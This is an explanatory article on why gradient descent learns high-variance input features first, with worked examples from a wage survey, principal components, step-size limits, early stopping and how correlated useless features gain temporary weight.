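# Why gradient descent learns high-variance input features first, and when that favours the wrong signal

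## What does it mean for gradient descent to learn one feature before another?

Gradient descent is the standard method for fitting a machine-learning model to data. It starts with more or less arbitrary settings, measures the error in the model's predictions, changes every setting slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. After enough repetitions, the model usually predicts well.

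Some properties of the input shape a model's predictions within the first few training steps, while others take far longer. In the simplest models, gradient descent learns higher-variance properties sooner, whether or not their variation is related to what the model is supposed to predict. This tendency is called the *learning-speed bias*.

### A model, a loss and a step

*Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, a tutorial for the Python library scikit-learn, predicts hourly wages using data on 534 workers from the 1985 Current Population Survey. The survey's variables include each worker's years of education, years of work experience, age and union membership. Each of these measurable properties of the input is a *feature*, and so is a fixed combination of them, such as age minus years of education. The wage is the *target*.

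A linear model predicts the target with a weighted sum of the features plus a constant:

predicted wage = w₁ × education + w₂ × experience + w₃ × union membership + b

Each weight is how many dollars the prediction rises when its feature goes up by one unit and the others stay fixed. Training means finding good values for the weights and b.

The usual measure of "good" is the squared loss, which is half the square of the difference between prediction and truth, averaged over all the workers. The half only makes the algebra tidier. Squaring gives large errors extra weight. *Linear Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, points out that a prediction off by 3 adds nine times as much to the loss as a prediction off by 1.

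The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. A gradient step subtracts from each weight its slope times a small number η, the learning rate or step size. For a linear model with squared loss, the step for feature j is

w_j ← w_j − η × average of (prediction error × x_j)

where x_j is the feature's value, which it is convenient to measure from its average. Say the model predicts $3 too much for a worker with ten more years of experience than average and one more year of schooling. That worker's share of the average lowers the experience weight in proportion to 30 and the education weight in proportion to 3. Nothing in the formula says which of the two weights was actually at fault. The correction simply scales with the feature's value, so a feature with a wide spread tends to get the larger corrections.

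Linear regression has an exact formula for the best weights, so fitting the data on 534 workers doesn't require gradient descent. Dive into Deep Learning explains that larger models do without such a formula because it requires too much computation when there are very many weights, and because no formula exists once a model has nonlinear layers. The linear case is still worth studying because we can work out its entire course of training by hand.

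### Variance, covariance and principal components

The variance of a feature is its average squared distance from its mean. The square root of the variance, the standard deviation, is in the feature's own units. In the wage survey, the standard deviation is 2.6 years for education and 12.4 years for experience, so the variances are about 7 and 153, and experience has about 22 times the variance of education.

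The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive when the two tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation, which has no units and lies between −1 and 1.

Features in real data are nearly always correlated. In the first five rows of the wage survey, for example, experience equals age minus years of education minus six, and the averages of the three columns fit the same rule to within a hundredth of a year. Presumably somebody calculated experience from the other two columns. Age and experience therefore carry almost the same information, so a linear model can hardly separate their effects. When scikit-learn refitted its model on 25 different subsets of the data, the experience weight was positive when the age weight was negative,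 and vice versa.

*Principal component analysis* (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016) describes how to replace correlated features with uncorrelated combinations of them. The first principal component is the weighted combination of features with the largest variance, with the squared weights required to sum to one because the variance could otherwise grow without limit. The second has the largest variance of all the combinations uncorrelated with the first, and so on, until there are as many components as features. Geometrically, this is a rotation of the data. Each component's weights form an eigenvector of the covariance matrix, the table of all the features' variances and covariances, and the corresponding eigenvalue is the component's variance.

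Jolliffe and Cadima's example uses nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal. The first principal component accounts for 78.8% of the variance and measures overall tooth size. The second accounts for 16.7% and contrasts length with height and width, so it describes shape. One compact cluster of teeth probably belongs to a single species, and in their plot it differs from the other teeth mainly in shape. Using only the direction in which the teeth vary most would therefore be a poor way to tell the species apart.

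### What counts as "learned"

During training each weight travels from its starting value to a final one. Comparing the raw sizes of the weights along the way is of little use, because they have different units and different destinations. The measure that makes sense is the fraction of the journey covered. If the weights start at zero, then

fraction of feature j learned at time t = w_j(t) / final value of w_j

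with time counted in gradient steps. Gradient descent learns one feature before another if the first feature's weight reaches a given fraction, say 90%, in fewer steps.

Suppose the final weights are $0.10 per year of experience and $2 per year of education, and that partway through training they are $0.09 and $0.25. Experience is then 90% learned and education about 13%, even though the education weight is larger and has moved further. This definition doesn't measure whether a feature is useful. It also works best when weights move steadily towards their final values, which correlated features can prevent.

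### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

When people call a feature "big", "strong" or "important", they may mean any of several things, four of which matter for the learning order.

*Input variance*, λ, is how much the feature varies across the data. The target plays no part in it.

The *coefficient*, β, is how much the target changes per unit of the feature, with the other features held fixed. Given plenty of data, the weight ends up at β.

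*Covariance with the target*, s, is how strongly the feature and the target vary together.

The *contribution*, c, is the part of the target's variance that the feature accounts for.

When the features are uncorrelated, s = λβ and c = λβ². The second formula is standard in statistics. Grömping (2007), in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, writes the variance of the target as a sum of terms β² × variance, one per feature, plus cross terms for every pair of correlated features, plus noise. Without correlation, the cross terms vanish and each feature's share of the variance is its own term, which is also how much the average squared error would rise if one left the feature out.

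When features are correlated, their covariances with the target become Σβ, where Σ is the features' covariance matrix and β is the vector of coefficients, as in *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (2026). Each feature's s therefore also depends on the coefficients of the features correlated with it. The contributions are harder to define, because each cross term belongs to a pair of features and, as Grömping explains, there is no obvious way to divide it between them.

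The table below shows the simple case, using three uncorrelated features of an imaginary workforce. The spreads for education and experience are close to those in the real survey, and the coefficients are in dollars per hour. Each feature's rank is in brackets.

| Feature | Input variance λ | Coefficient β | Covariance with target s = λβ | Contribution c = λβ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience (years) | 144 (1st) | 0.10 (3rd) | 14.4 (2nd) | 1.44 (3rd) |
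| Education (years) | 9 (2nd) | 2 (2nd) | 18 (1st) | 36 (1st) |
| Union member (0 or 1) | 0.25 (3rd) | 4 (1st) | 1 (3rd) | 4 (2nd) |

The three features rank in a different order in each column. Experience varies most but accounts for the smallest share of the variance that the three features explain, at 3.5%, compared with 87% for education.

If all three weights start at zero, one gradient step with η = 0.001 moves the weights by 0.0144 for experience, 0.018 for education and 0.001 for union membership. Education moves furthest because the size of the first step depends on s. But experience has covered 14% of the distance to its final weight, compared with 0.9% for education and 0.025% for union membership. After fifteen steps, the figures are 90%, 13% and 0.4%, so gradient descent learns experience first by the definition above.

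A feature can be learned first without being the first to bring the error down. Learning 13% of education has already removed about six times as much squared error as learning 90% of experience, because education accounted for much more of the error at the start.

The choice of units can also change which feature gradient descent learns first. If experience is measured in decades, its variance drops to 1.44, its coefficient rises to 1, and its covariance with the target falls to 1.44, but its contribution is still 1.44. Education now has the largest variance, so gradient descent learns education first, although nothing about the workforce has changed. *Variable importance in regression models* (Grömping, 2015) criticises raw coefficients for the same reason, using the example of height, whose coefficient is much larger in metres than in centimetres. Of the four quantities, only c does not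 depend on the units.

The real wage data show how misleading a raw coefficient can be. scikit-learn fitted the logarithm of the wage, and the largest weight in the model, at −0.117, belonged to not being in a union. A year of education got 0.055, which corresponds to about 13% more pay. On those numbers union membership looks like the dominant factor. After multiplying each weight by its feature's standard deviation, scikit-learn found that age, experience and education had the most influence on the predictions. (Age and experience are the tangled pair from before, so their individual scores deserve some suspicion.)

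Contribution is only one meaning of importance, and statisticians have argued about the others for decades. Grömping's review describes a scheme by Achen that uses the raw coefficient to measure a feature's theoretical importance, and the coefficient times the feature's mean to measure its influence on the level of the target. Achen thought that importance in the sense of spread was not usually of interest. That may be right for someone trying to explain wages, but contribution is the natural measure for a model that has to keep its squared error low, because it is exactly how much that error grows if the model ignores the feature.

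### When speed and importance disagree

In a linear model, gradient descent learns each uncorrelated direction at an effective rate equal to the step size times the direction's variance λ, a relation that also appears in *Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target* (2026). Hacohen and Weinshall (2022), in *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*, prove a similar result for linear networks with many wide layers, which converge faster along the larger principal components. They stress that these components depend only on the inputs, not the labels. A feature's contribution to the target, however, scales with λβ², where β is its coefficient. Both speed and contribution increase with λ, so they will often agree, but differences in β can make a low-variance feature decisive and leave a high-variance one contributing almost nothing.

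Gradient descent's bias towards learning high-variance input directions first helps when the target depends mostly on those directions, which is called high *alignment*, because the model learns the useful features early. If the target depends on low-variance directions instead, the model spends its early training on features that hardly matter.

The order in which a model learns features matters when training ends before the weights reach their final values. If training runs to convergence, a plain linear model with enough data and no redundant features ends up with the same weights regardless of the order. *Early stopping* means ending training before the training loss has reached its minimum. People do this on purpose because, as Hacohen and Weinshall note, accuracy on new data is often highest before convergence. If the wage model's training stops at step fifteen, its weight on experience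 is nearly correct, but its weight on education is only an eighth of what it should be.

The reply may also fail when the model is a nonlinear network and two features compete to predict the same label. A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in training but fails when conditions change. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give the example of a network that relies on the grass in cow photographs and fails to recognise a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a shortcut more precisely as a feature that carries information about the target that the core feature lacks during training, and carries none in deployment.

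Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, from its *availability*, how easily a model can extract it. This is similar to the distinction between importance and speed. One way they raise availability is to increase the feature's amplitude. Models don't always learn the shortcut first, however. In experiments with bird photographs, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that early in training a model learned one shortcut label faster than the true label and another more slowly.

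If unequal variances cause the problem, an obvious response is *whitening*, which rotates and rescales the inputs so that all directions are uncorrelated and have the same variance. The common practice of dividing each feature by its standard deviation equalises the variances of the original features but leaves them correlated, so the principal components still have unequal variances.

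## How does a feature's variance set the speed at which it is learned?

Whitening can help only if unequal variances cause the unequal learning speeds. For a linear model with uncorrelated features, a short calculation proves that they do and gives the exact value of every weight at every moment of training.

### The path of a single weight

Suppose the target is β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ and so on, plus noise unrelated to the features, with every feature measured from its average. If the model's current weights are w₁, w₂ and so on, its error on one example is the sum of (w_k − β_k)x_k over all the features, minus the noise. To get the step for feature j, gradient descent multiplies this error by x_j and averages over the data. Any term containing two different features averages to zero, because the features are uncorrelated, and so does the noise term. Only (w_j − β_j) times the average of x_j² is left,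 and that average is the variance λ_j. The step is therefore

w_j ← w_j − ηλ_j(w_j − β_j)

Every step closes a fraction ηλ_j of the remaining gap between the weight and its destination.

When a weight is off by some amount, it causes a prediction error proportional to the feature's value, x_j, and gradient descent multiplies that error by x_j again to get the correction. So a feature with three times the spread gets nine times the correction when its weight is off by the same amount.

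When the steps are small, they blend into a smooth curve. Let t be the number of steps times η. Each weight then changes at the rate λ(β − w), and if it starts from zero its path is

w(t) = β(1 − e^(−λt))

Dividing by β gives the fraction learned, 1 − e^(−λt), which no longer contains the coefficient. A feature with a large coefficient does set off faster, since its initial speed is λβ, the covariance with the target s, but it has proportionately further to go. Whatever its coefficient, a feature is half learned at t = 0.69/λ, 90% learned at 2.3/λ and 95% learned at 3/λ. (With correlated features the same formula holds for the principal components instead of the original features.)

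### Two features, one fast and one important

The simplest case of a mismatch between speed and importance needs only two uncorrelated features.

| | Input variance λ | Coefficient β | Covariance with target s | Contribution c | 95% learned at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 10 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | t = 0.3 |
| Feature 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | t = 3 |

At t = 0.3, feature 1 is 95% learned and feature 2 only 26%, although feature 2 contributes 2.5 times as much to the target. Gradient descent wouldn't learn feature 2 any faster if it were more important. With a coefficient of 100, feature 2 would contribute 25,000 times as much as feature 1 and would still be 26% learned at t = 0.3.

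The smooth formula is accurate enough for ordinary step sizes. With η = 0.01, t = 0.3 corresponds to 30 steps, after which the exact fractions are 95.8% and 26.0%.

### Why the loss curve hides the unfinished feature

People who train models usually watch the loss, not the fraction learned of each feature. While a weight is still off its destination, its feature adds λ(w − β)² to the average squared error, and putting in the formula for w turns this into

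c × e^(−2λt)

The contribution c is how much error there is to remove, and the variance λ is how fast it goes. In the two-feature example, leaving out the noise, the squared error develops like this:

| t | Feature 1 learned | Feature 2 learned | Error left from feature 1 | Error left from feature 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.400 | 1.000 | 1.400 |
| 0.1 | 63% | 10% | 0.054 | 0.819 | 0.873 |
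| 0.3 | 95% | 26% | 0.001 | 0.549 | 0.550 |
| 1 | 100% | 63% | 0.000 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| 3 | 100% | 95% | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Feature 1 accounts for 29% of the initial error but 80% of the speed at which the error initially falls, so progress slows sharply once feature 1 is nearly learned. By t = 0.3, the total error has dropped by 61% and is falling at about a ninth of its original rate. Someone who stopped training when the rate reached a tenth of its original value would stop at t = 0.35, with feature 2 30% learned and more than a third of the avoidable error remaining.

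On a plot, the loss drops steeply and then declines slowly, which looks much like a model that has finished learning. Real data make the difference harder to see, because noise in the target sets a minimum loss that nobody knows in advance. When the loss has nearly levelled off, it could be close to that minimum, or the model could still have a low-variance feature to learn.

*Why Momentum Really Works*, an online explainer about optimisation, gives the same sum, with one term per eigenvalue, for any loss that is quadratic in the weights. The sum explains a pattern that most people who train models have seen, in which the loss falls sharply in the first few steps and then much more slowly, once most of the remaining loss comes from directions with small eigenvalues.

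*Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) analyses a classifier with one fast and one slow direction. Under certain conditions, its test error plateaus long after the fast direction has converged, and starts to fall only when the slow direction has made enough progress. The length of the plateau is inversely proportional to the step size times the variance of the slow direction, so at a fixed step size, a tenth of the variance makes the plateau ten times as long.

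With thousands of features, the loss curve usually has no visible bend between a fast phase and a slow one. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) explains that the error in a single direction decays exponentially, but the total error follows a power law if it is spread over many directions and enough of it lies in those with very small eigenvalues. If the loss falls as 1/√t, for example, halving it takes four times the original training time and halving it again takes sixteen times the original, with no clear end point on the curve.

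Language is an extreme case. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) studies a linear model that predicts the next word from the current one. Each word in the vocabulary has its own feature, which is 1 when that word is the current one and 0 otherwise. The paper doesn't subtract the features' averages, so a feature's average square takes the place of its variance. Because the feature is always 0 or 1, its average square equals the word's frequency. Gradient descent therefore first learns which words tend to follow common words.

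Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, by which the nth most common word is 1/n as frequent as the most common one. Each rare word is slow to learn, and there are so many that together they make up much of the loss. Kunstner and Bach prove that, under Zipf's law, the number of steps needed to reach a small error grows almost in proportion to vocabulary size. Their formula is exact only in the limit of very large vocabularies. For 30,000 words, it gives roughly 90 steps to remove half of the avoidable loss and more than 5,000 to remove 90%. When they trained the model on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, with a vocabulary of 32,000, the loss stayed close to the prediction.

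### The largest variance limits the step

Since t is the number of steps times the step size, a larger step size reduces the number of steps needed to learn slow features, but the fastest feature limits how large the step size can be.

After k steps of gradient descent, the gap between a weight and its optimal value is (1 − ηλ)^k times its original value. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) derives this for weights that start at zero. If ηλ is below 1, the gap shrinks steadily, and if it is exactly 1, the gap closes in a single step. Between 1 and 2, the weight overshoots its optimal value at every step, but by less each time. Above 2, it overshoots by more each time and diverges.

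*On the stability of learning* (Vastola, 2026) finds the same three regimes in a one-weight model of a synapse that receives its gradient only occasionally. When gradient signals are rarer, each one has to make a larger correction, and below a critical rate learning becomes unstable. When the inputs are uncorrelated, the largest input variance determines that critical rate.

All the weights share one step size, η, so training is stable only if η is below 2/λmax, where λmax is the largest variance. In the two-feature example, the limit is 0.2. The table shows how many steps each weight needs to get within 5% of its final value and stay there.

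| Step size η | Steps for feature 1 | Steps for feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 59 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 29 |
| 0.18 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.19 | 29 | 15 |
| 0.25 | never | 11 |

If feature 2 were the only feature, a step size of 1 would be safe and gradient descent would learn it in a single step. Feature 1 matters less to the target, but its variance requires a smaller step size, so gradient descent needs more steps to learn feature 2.

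A common choice is η = 1/λmax, which is half the limit. The weight on the feature with the smallest variance then needs about λmax/λmin steps to cover the first 63% of the distance to its final value. The ratio λmax/λmin is called the *condition number*. It is 10 in the example, but can be in the millions in real problems.

The last two rows of the table seem to contradict the claim that gradient descent learns high-variance features first. At η = 0.19, feature 2 is learned well before feature 1, whose weight is still oscillating around its final value. *On the Benefits of Large Learning Rates for Kernel Methods* (Beugnot, Mairal and Rudi, 2022) shows that above a step size of 2/(λmax + λmin), the direction with the largest variance converges more slowly than the one with the smallest. In the example this threshold is 0.182, which is also the step size that minimises the total training time.

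So the learning-speed bias depends on the step size not being too close to the limit. This exception is minor for a simple linear model. When the largest variance is 1,000 times the smallest, the order in which those two features are learned reverses only for step sizes within about 0.1% of the limit. The exception may matter more for deep networks. Beugnot and colleagues point out that researchers have often found networks training at the edge of this limit, with the largest curvature of the loss near 2/η, where η is the step size.

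Most training uses *stochastic* gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from one example or a small batch instead of the whole dataset. *Critical step size of stochastic gradient descent for a linear neuron* (Valeyre, 2026) solves this case exactly for normally distributed inputs and one new example per step. The limit on the step size depends on all the variances. For a loss with a factor of 1/2 in front, it lies between 2/(sum of the variances + 2λmax) and 2/(sum of the variances). In the two-feature example, the limit drops from 0.2 to about 0.066. With 1,000 features of variance 1, it drops from 2 to about 0.002.

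Averaging over a batch of examples raises the limit on the step size, at first in proportion to the batch size. Adding features with tiny variances hardly lowers this limit, but those features are slow to learn. Valeyre notes that a larger step can't make up for this, because the sum of all the variances still limits the step size.

### Le Cun, Kanter and Solla on eigenvalues and training time

Signal-processing engineers knew much of this before neural networks became popular. The linear model that learns from one example at a time is their least-mean-squares filter, and papers on these filters in the 1980s already contained the stability condition that Valeyre derives.

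Le Cun, Kanter and Solla (1991) calculated the training time of a simple network from the eigenvalues of its inputs' covariance matrix in *Eigenvalues of covariance matrices*, the classic reference in neural-network research. A companion paper, *Second Order Properties of Error Surfaces*, gives the argument. For a single linear unit with squared loss, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss is the inputs' covariance matrix, so the weights move independently along each eigenvector, with the step limit of 2/λ and the training time of λmax/λmin described above.

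Le Cun and colleagues' main calculation concerned random inputs that all have the same true variance. With unlimited data, the condition number would be 1, but in a finite sample some directions vary more than others by chance. With four training examples per input, the largest eigenvalue is nine times the smallest. With one example per input, the smallest eigenvalue is nearly zero and the training time becomes very long. More examples make the eigenvalues more equal but also make each pass through the data longer, so training is fastest at an intermediate size, which in theory is 5.8 examples per input. When they trained a linear unit with 100 inputs, the best size was between four and five examples per input.

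LeCun, Simard and Pearlmutter later developed a way to estimate the largest eigenvalue with little computation, so the learning rate could be set without calculating the whole matrix. An accurate estimate took between one hundred and a few hundred presentations of training examples.

### Units and averages

A very large variance often comes from an arbitrary choice about how to record the data. Course notes from Willamette University describe a model whose only input is a car's weight in pounds. The weights average about 3,000, with a standard deviation of about 1,000. The notes estimate that the learning rate would have to be below 10⁻⁷. At that rate, the model's constant b would take 10 million steps to move by 0.1.

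Using pounds is only part of the problem, because the formulas so far also assumed that every feature is measured from its average. If it isn't, the average of x² replaces the variance in those formulas. This average equals the variance plus the square of the mean. For the cars, it is 1 million plus 9 million, so most of it comes from the mean. An uncentred feature also overlaps with the constant b, which acts as the weight of a feature that always equals 1.

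With the notes' rough figures, the condition number of this two-parameter model is about 100 million. Subtracting the mean reduces it to 1 million, and measuring in thousands of pounds instead reduces it to 119. Doing both reduces it to 1.

A non-zero mean slows learning more when there are many inputs. Le Cun and colleagues considered N independent inputs, each with mean m and variance v. With plenty of data, all but one of the eigenvalues equal v, and the last is Nm² + v. Its eigenvector gives every input the same weight. If all the inputs tend to be positive, raising all the weights together shifts every prediction in the same direction, and the shift grows with the number of inputs. With 100 inputs of mean 1 and variance 1, the largest eigenvalue is 101 and the others are 1, even though all the inputs have the same variance. Gradient descent has to use a step small enough for this one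 direction, which mostly measures the overall average of the inputs.

They recommended subtracting the mean from every input, and they applied the same reasoning inside the network, where one layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. Many networks at the time used the logistic function, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1 and so have a positive mean. People had noticed that networks trained faster with the hyperbolic tangent, which runs from −1 to 1, and the large eigenvalue explained why. *Efficient Backprop* (Le Cun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) later collected practical training tricks and explained why they work.

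The problem returned with ReLU, a function now common in neural networks that replaces negative values with zero, so its average output is positive. *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the largest curvature eigenvalues of trained networks to this positive average. *Hyperparameter Transfer for Dense Associative Memories* (2026) traces a single outlying eigenvalue to the positive average of powers of ReLU, and concludes that the activations need centring.

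## What changes when features are correlated?

The formula 1 − e^(−λt) holds for each feature only because every term that mixes two features averages to zero. When features are correlated, the mixed terms remain, so an error in one feature's weight changes the updates for every feature correlated with it. A feature's own variance no longer determines how fast gradient descent learns it, and a feature with no effect on the target can temporarily get a nonzero weight.

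### Rotating the problem

For small steps, all the weights together follow the equation

dw/dt = Σ(β − w)

where w is the vector of current weights, β the vector of coefficients and Σ the features' covariance matrix. If Σ has entries off its diagonal, the weights can't move independently.

Principal components remove the mixing. Let v_i be the eigenvector of Σ that defines component i, and λ_i the component's variance. The model's weight on component i is the dot product v_i·w, and the value it should reach is v_i·β. Taking the dot product of both sides of the equation with v_i, and using Σv_i = λ_i v_i, gives

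rate of change of v_i·w = λ_i(v_i·β − v_i·w)

This is the equation for a single uncorrelated feature, so the weight on component i, starting from zero, is (v_i·β)(1 − e^(−λ_i t)).

Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, give the same solution for any finite dataset, with the sample covariance matrix in place of Σ and the least-squares weights in place of β. The steps don't need to be tiny or equal. Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova (2024), in *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression*, prove that the errors along the components evolve independently under any schedule of step sizes. If every step is smaller than 1/λmax, each one removes the largest fraction of the error along the component with the largest variance, so gradient descent learns the components in the same order under any such schedule.

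The weight on an original feature j is a sum over the components:

w_j(t) = sum over i of v_ij (v_i·β)(1 − e^(−λ_i t))

where v_ij is feature j's weight in component i. Gradient descent therefore learns a named feature in several stages, one for each component that contains it. The part belonging to high-variance components arrives early and the rest arrives late. These parts can have opposite signs, in which case the weight may overshoot its final value or start off in the wrong direction. "Fraction learned" is then a poor description of progress, and for a feature whose coefficient is zero it has no meaning at all.

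### False credit

If a firm sets pay by years of experience and ignores age, age has a coefficient of zero. But older workers tend to have more experience, so they tend to earn more, and age therefore has a positive covariance with pay.

The first gradient step from zero moves each weight in proportion to its feature's covariance with the target, so the weight on age rises. This is *false credit*, meaning weight that a feature gains through its correlation with a useful one.

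The useless feature can even start faster than the useful one. Let the useful feature have standard deviation σ_u and coefficient β, let the useless feature have standard deviation σ_v and coefficient 0, and let their correlation be ρ. Their covariances with the target are

useful: βσ_u²

useless: βρσ_uσ_v

Dividing both by βσ_u shows that the useless weight starts faster when

ρσ_v > σ_u

The correlation times the useless feature's standard deviation must exceed the useful feature's standard deviation. If the correlation is negative, the useless feature's weight becomes negative, and the condition uses the correlation's absolute value. Two features with equal standard deviations can't meet this condition, because a correlation can't exceed 1.

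A feature's effect on the predictions depends on its weight times its standard deviation, which increases the useless feature's advantage. The useless feature initially moves the predictions more than the useful one if ρσ_v² > σ_u². For example, if the correlation is 0.6 and the useless feature's standard deviation is 1.5 times the useful one's, the useless feature's weight rises 10% more slowly, but its initial effect on the predictions is 35% larger.

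### A correlated pair

Suppose the useful feature has variance 1 and coefficient 1, the useless feature has variance 9 and coefficient 0, and their correlation is 0.6. Their covariance is 0.6 × 1 × 3 = 1.8, so the covariance matrix is

| | Useful | Useless |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | 1 | 1.8 |
| Useless | 1.8 | 9 |

The covariance with the target is 1 for the useful feature and 1.8 for the useless one, so the useless feature's weight initially changes 1.8 times as fast as the useful feature's.

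The eigenvalues are about 9.39 and 0.61. The high-variance component is 0.21 × useful + 0.98 × useless, which is mostly the useless feature. The low-variance component is 0.98 × useful − 0.21 × useless. Putting these into the sum over components gives

useful weight = 0.044(1 − e^(−9.39t)) + 0.956(1 − e^(−0.61t))

useless weight = 0.205(e^(−0.61t) − e^(−9.39t))

Gradient descent learns less than 5% of the useful weight at the fast rate. The useless weight is a difference of two exponentials, so it rises quickly and then declines slowly.

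| t | Useful weight | Useless weight | Useless weight × standard deviation | Squared error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The useless weight peaks near 0.16 at t ≈ 0.31, when the useful weight is about 0.21. Multiplying each weight by its feature's standard deviation (3 for the useless feature, 1 for the useful one) shows that the predictions then depend more than twice as much on the useless feature. By this measure, the useful feature doesn't have the larger effect until t ≈ 0.74. From then on, the useless weight decays with a time constant of 1/0.61, or about 1.6, which is the time it takes to fall by 63%.

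The turning point has a simple explanation. The rate of change of the useless weight is 1.8 × (1 − useful weight) − 9 × useless weight, which is zero when

useless weight = 0.2 × (1 − useful weight)

The right-hand side is the best weight for the useless feature given that the useful feature's weight is still too small. Until training has finished, the useless feature compensates for that shortfall, so removing it would make the predictions worse, and its weight can fall only as the useful weight rises.

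The useless feature also slows down learning of the useful one. If the useful feature, which has variance 1, were the only input, gradient descent would learn 95% of its weight by t = 3. With the correlated useless feature present, this takes until t = 4.8, because fitting the useless feature has already removed some of the error that would have increased the useful weight.

None of this harms predictions on data where the correlation still holds. By t = 0.31, training has removed 60% of the squared error. But if the two features then became independent, with their variances unchanged, the same weights would give a squared error of 0.85 instead of 0.40, compared with 1 for always predicting the average.

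Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, measure this kind of reliance in linear models with many useful and useless inputs. They keep the useless inputs, replace the useful ones with fresh, unrelated ones, and calculate the covariance between the model's output and the original label. A model that ignores the useless inputs scores zero. In the correlated pair, the score is 1.8 times the weight on the useless input, so it peaks at about 0.29 and then returns to zero.

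They prove that the expected score is zero for the ordinary least-squares solution, which gradient descent reaches if the data determine the weights uniquely. The expected score is generally not zero under *ridge regression*, which adds a penalty on the squared weights. Ali and colleagues show that ridge regression and early stopping both shrink the weights on low-variance components the most, and that they behave similarly when the penalty is about 1/t. With unlimited data, the weight on the useless feature in the correlated pair peaks at 0.12 under ridge regression, at a penalty of 2.4, compared with 0.16 under gradient descent.

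Bombari and Mondelli also derive an upper limit on how much a model relies on the useless inputs. The limit rises with the largest variance among the useless directions and with how closely the useless inputs follow the useful ones. To test the role of variance, they trained a regression model to distinguish boats from trucks in photographs, treating the background as the useless part. They whitened the backgrounds to different degrees, and the more evenly this spread the variance across the background's directions, the less the model relied on the background.

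In the same experiment, models that relied more on the background had lower test error on ordinary photographs. A blue background helps identify boats as long as most boats are on water. Choosing a stopping time or a ridge penalty by its error on similar data may therefore lead to a model that depends on the background.

### When two features are almost the same

The correction is slow because gradient descent can separate two correlated features only by how they differ. If the useless feature has much larger variance, the smaller eigenvalue is roughly σ_u²(1 − ρ²), the variance of the useful feature among examples with the same value of the useless one. For the correlated pair, this approximation gives 0.64, and the true eigenvalue is 0.61.

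As the correlation approaches 1, this leftover variance approaches zero. In the next table, the variances stay at 1 and 9 and only the correlation changes.

| Correlation | Smaller eigenvalue | Peak useless weight | Useful weight at the peak | Useful feature 95% learned at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | – | t = 3.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.23 | t = 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.21 | t = 4.8 |
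| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.15 | t = 17 |
| 0.99 | 0.018 | 0.29 | 0.11 | t = 161 |

A correlation of 0.3 barely affects training time, but one of 0.99 makes training more than fifty times as long. A larger step size doesn't fix this, because the largest eigenvalue, which limits the step size, stays between 9 and 10 across these correlations.

The loss curve barely shows that the model is relying on the wrong feature. At a correlation of 0.99, the squared error has fallen by more than 98% by the time the useless feature's weight peaks, even though the useful feature's weight has reached only 0.11. The remaining error is tiny because the two features are nearly interchangeable on the training data. If they later became independent, the squared error would be about 1.57, considerably worse than always predicting the average.

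At a correlation of exactly 1, gradient descent never makes the correction. The useless feature is then always three times the useful one, and gradient descent from zero converges to weights of 0.1 on the useful feature and 0.3 on the useless one. The predictions are perfect (0.1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1), so further training doesn't change the weights. Similarly, one combination of age, education and experience in the wage survey probably doesn't vary at all, so gradient descent leaves the weight along it where it started.

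*Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks* (2023) describes a similar effect in two-layer networks that process two kinds of input separately before combining them. The weights for the input learned first temporarily reflect the contribution of a correlated input as well as that input's own.

### Useless features with no useful relatives

A useless feature that is uncorrelated with all the useful ones has zero covariance with the target. In a linear model whose weights start at zero, its weight stays at zero, apart from the effect of chance correlations in a finite sample. But neural networks start with random weights, so training has to remove the initial weights on useless inputs.

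Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio (2024), in *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect*, study this removal in linear networks, which pass the input through several layers of weights with no nonlinear function in between. They prove that each step of full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole dataset, multiplies a first-layer weight on an irrelevant input by

1 − η × a × (average square of the input)

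Here a measures how strongly the later layers use the neuron that the weight feeds into. For a centred input, the average square is the variance, so full-batch training removes irrelevant inputs faster when their variance is higher, just as it learns high-variance features faster.

Training on small batches shrinks the weight further because, on average, it subtracts another term from the multiplier, proportional to η²/b, where b is the batch size. For example, suppose the target is always 0 and the dataset has two examples, with inputs 1 and 3, so the average squared input is 5. If ηa = 0.05, two full-batch steps multiply the weight by 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, while two steps that use one example each multiply it by 0.95 × 0.55 = 0.5225. The factors average 0.75 in both cases, but the product of two unequal factors is smaller than the square of their average.

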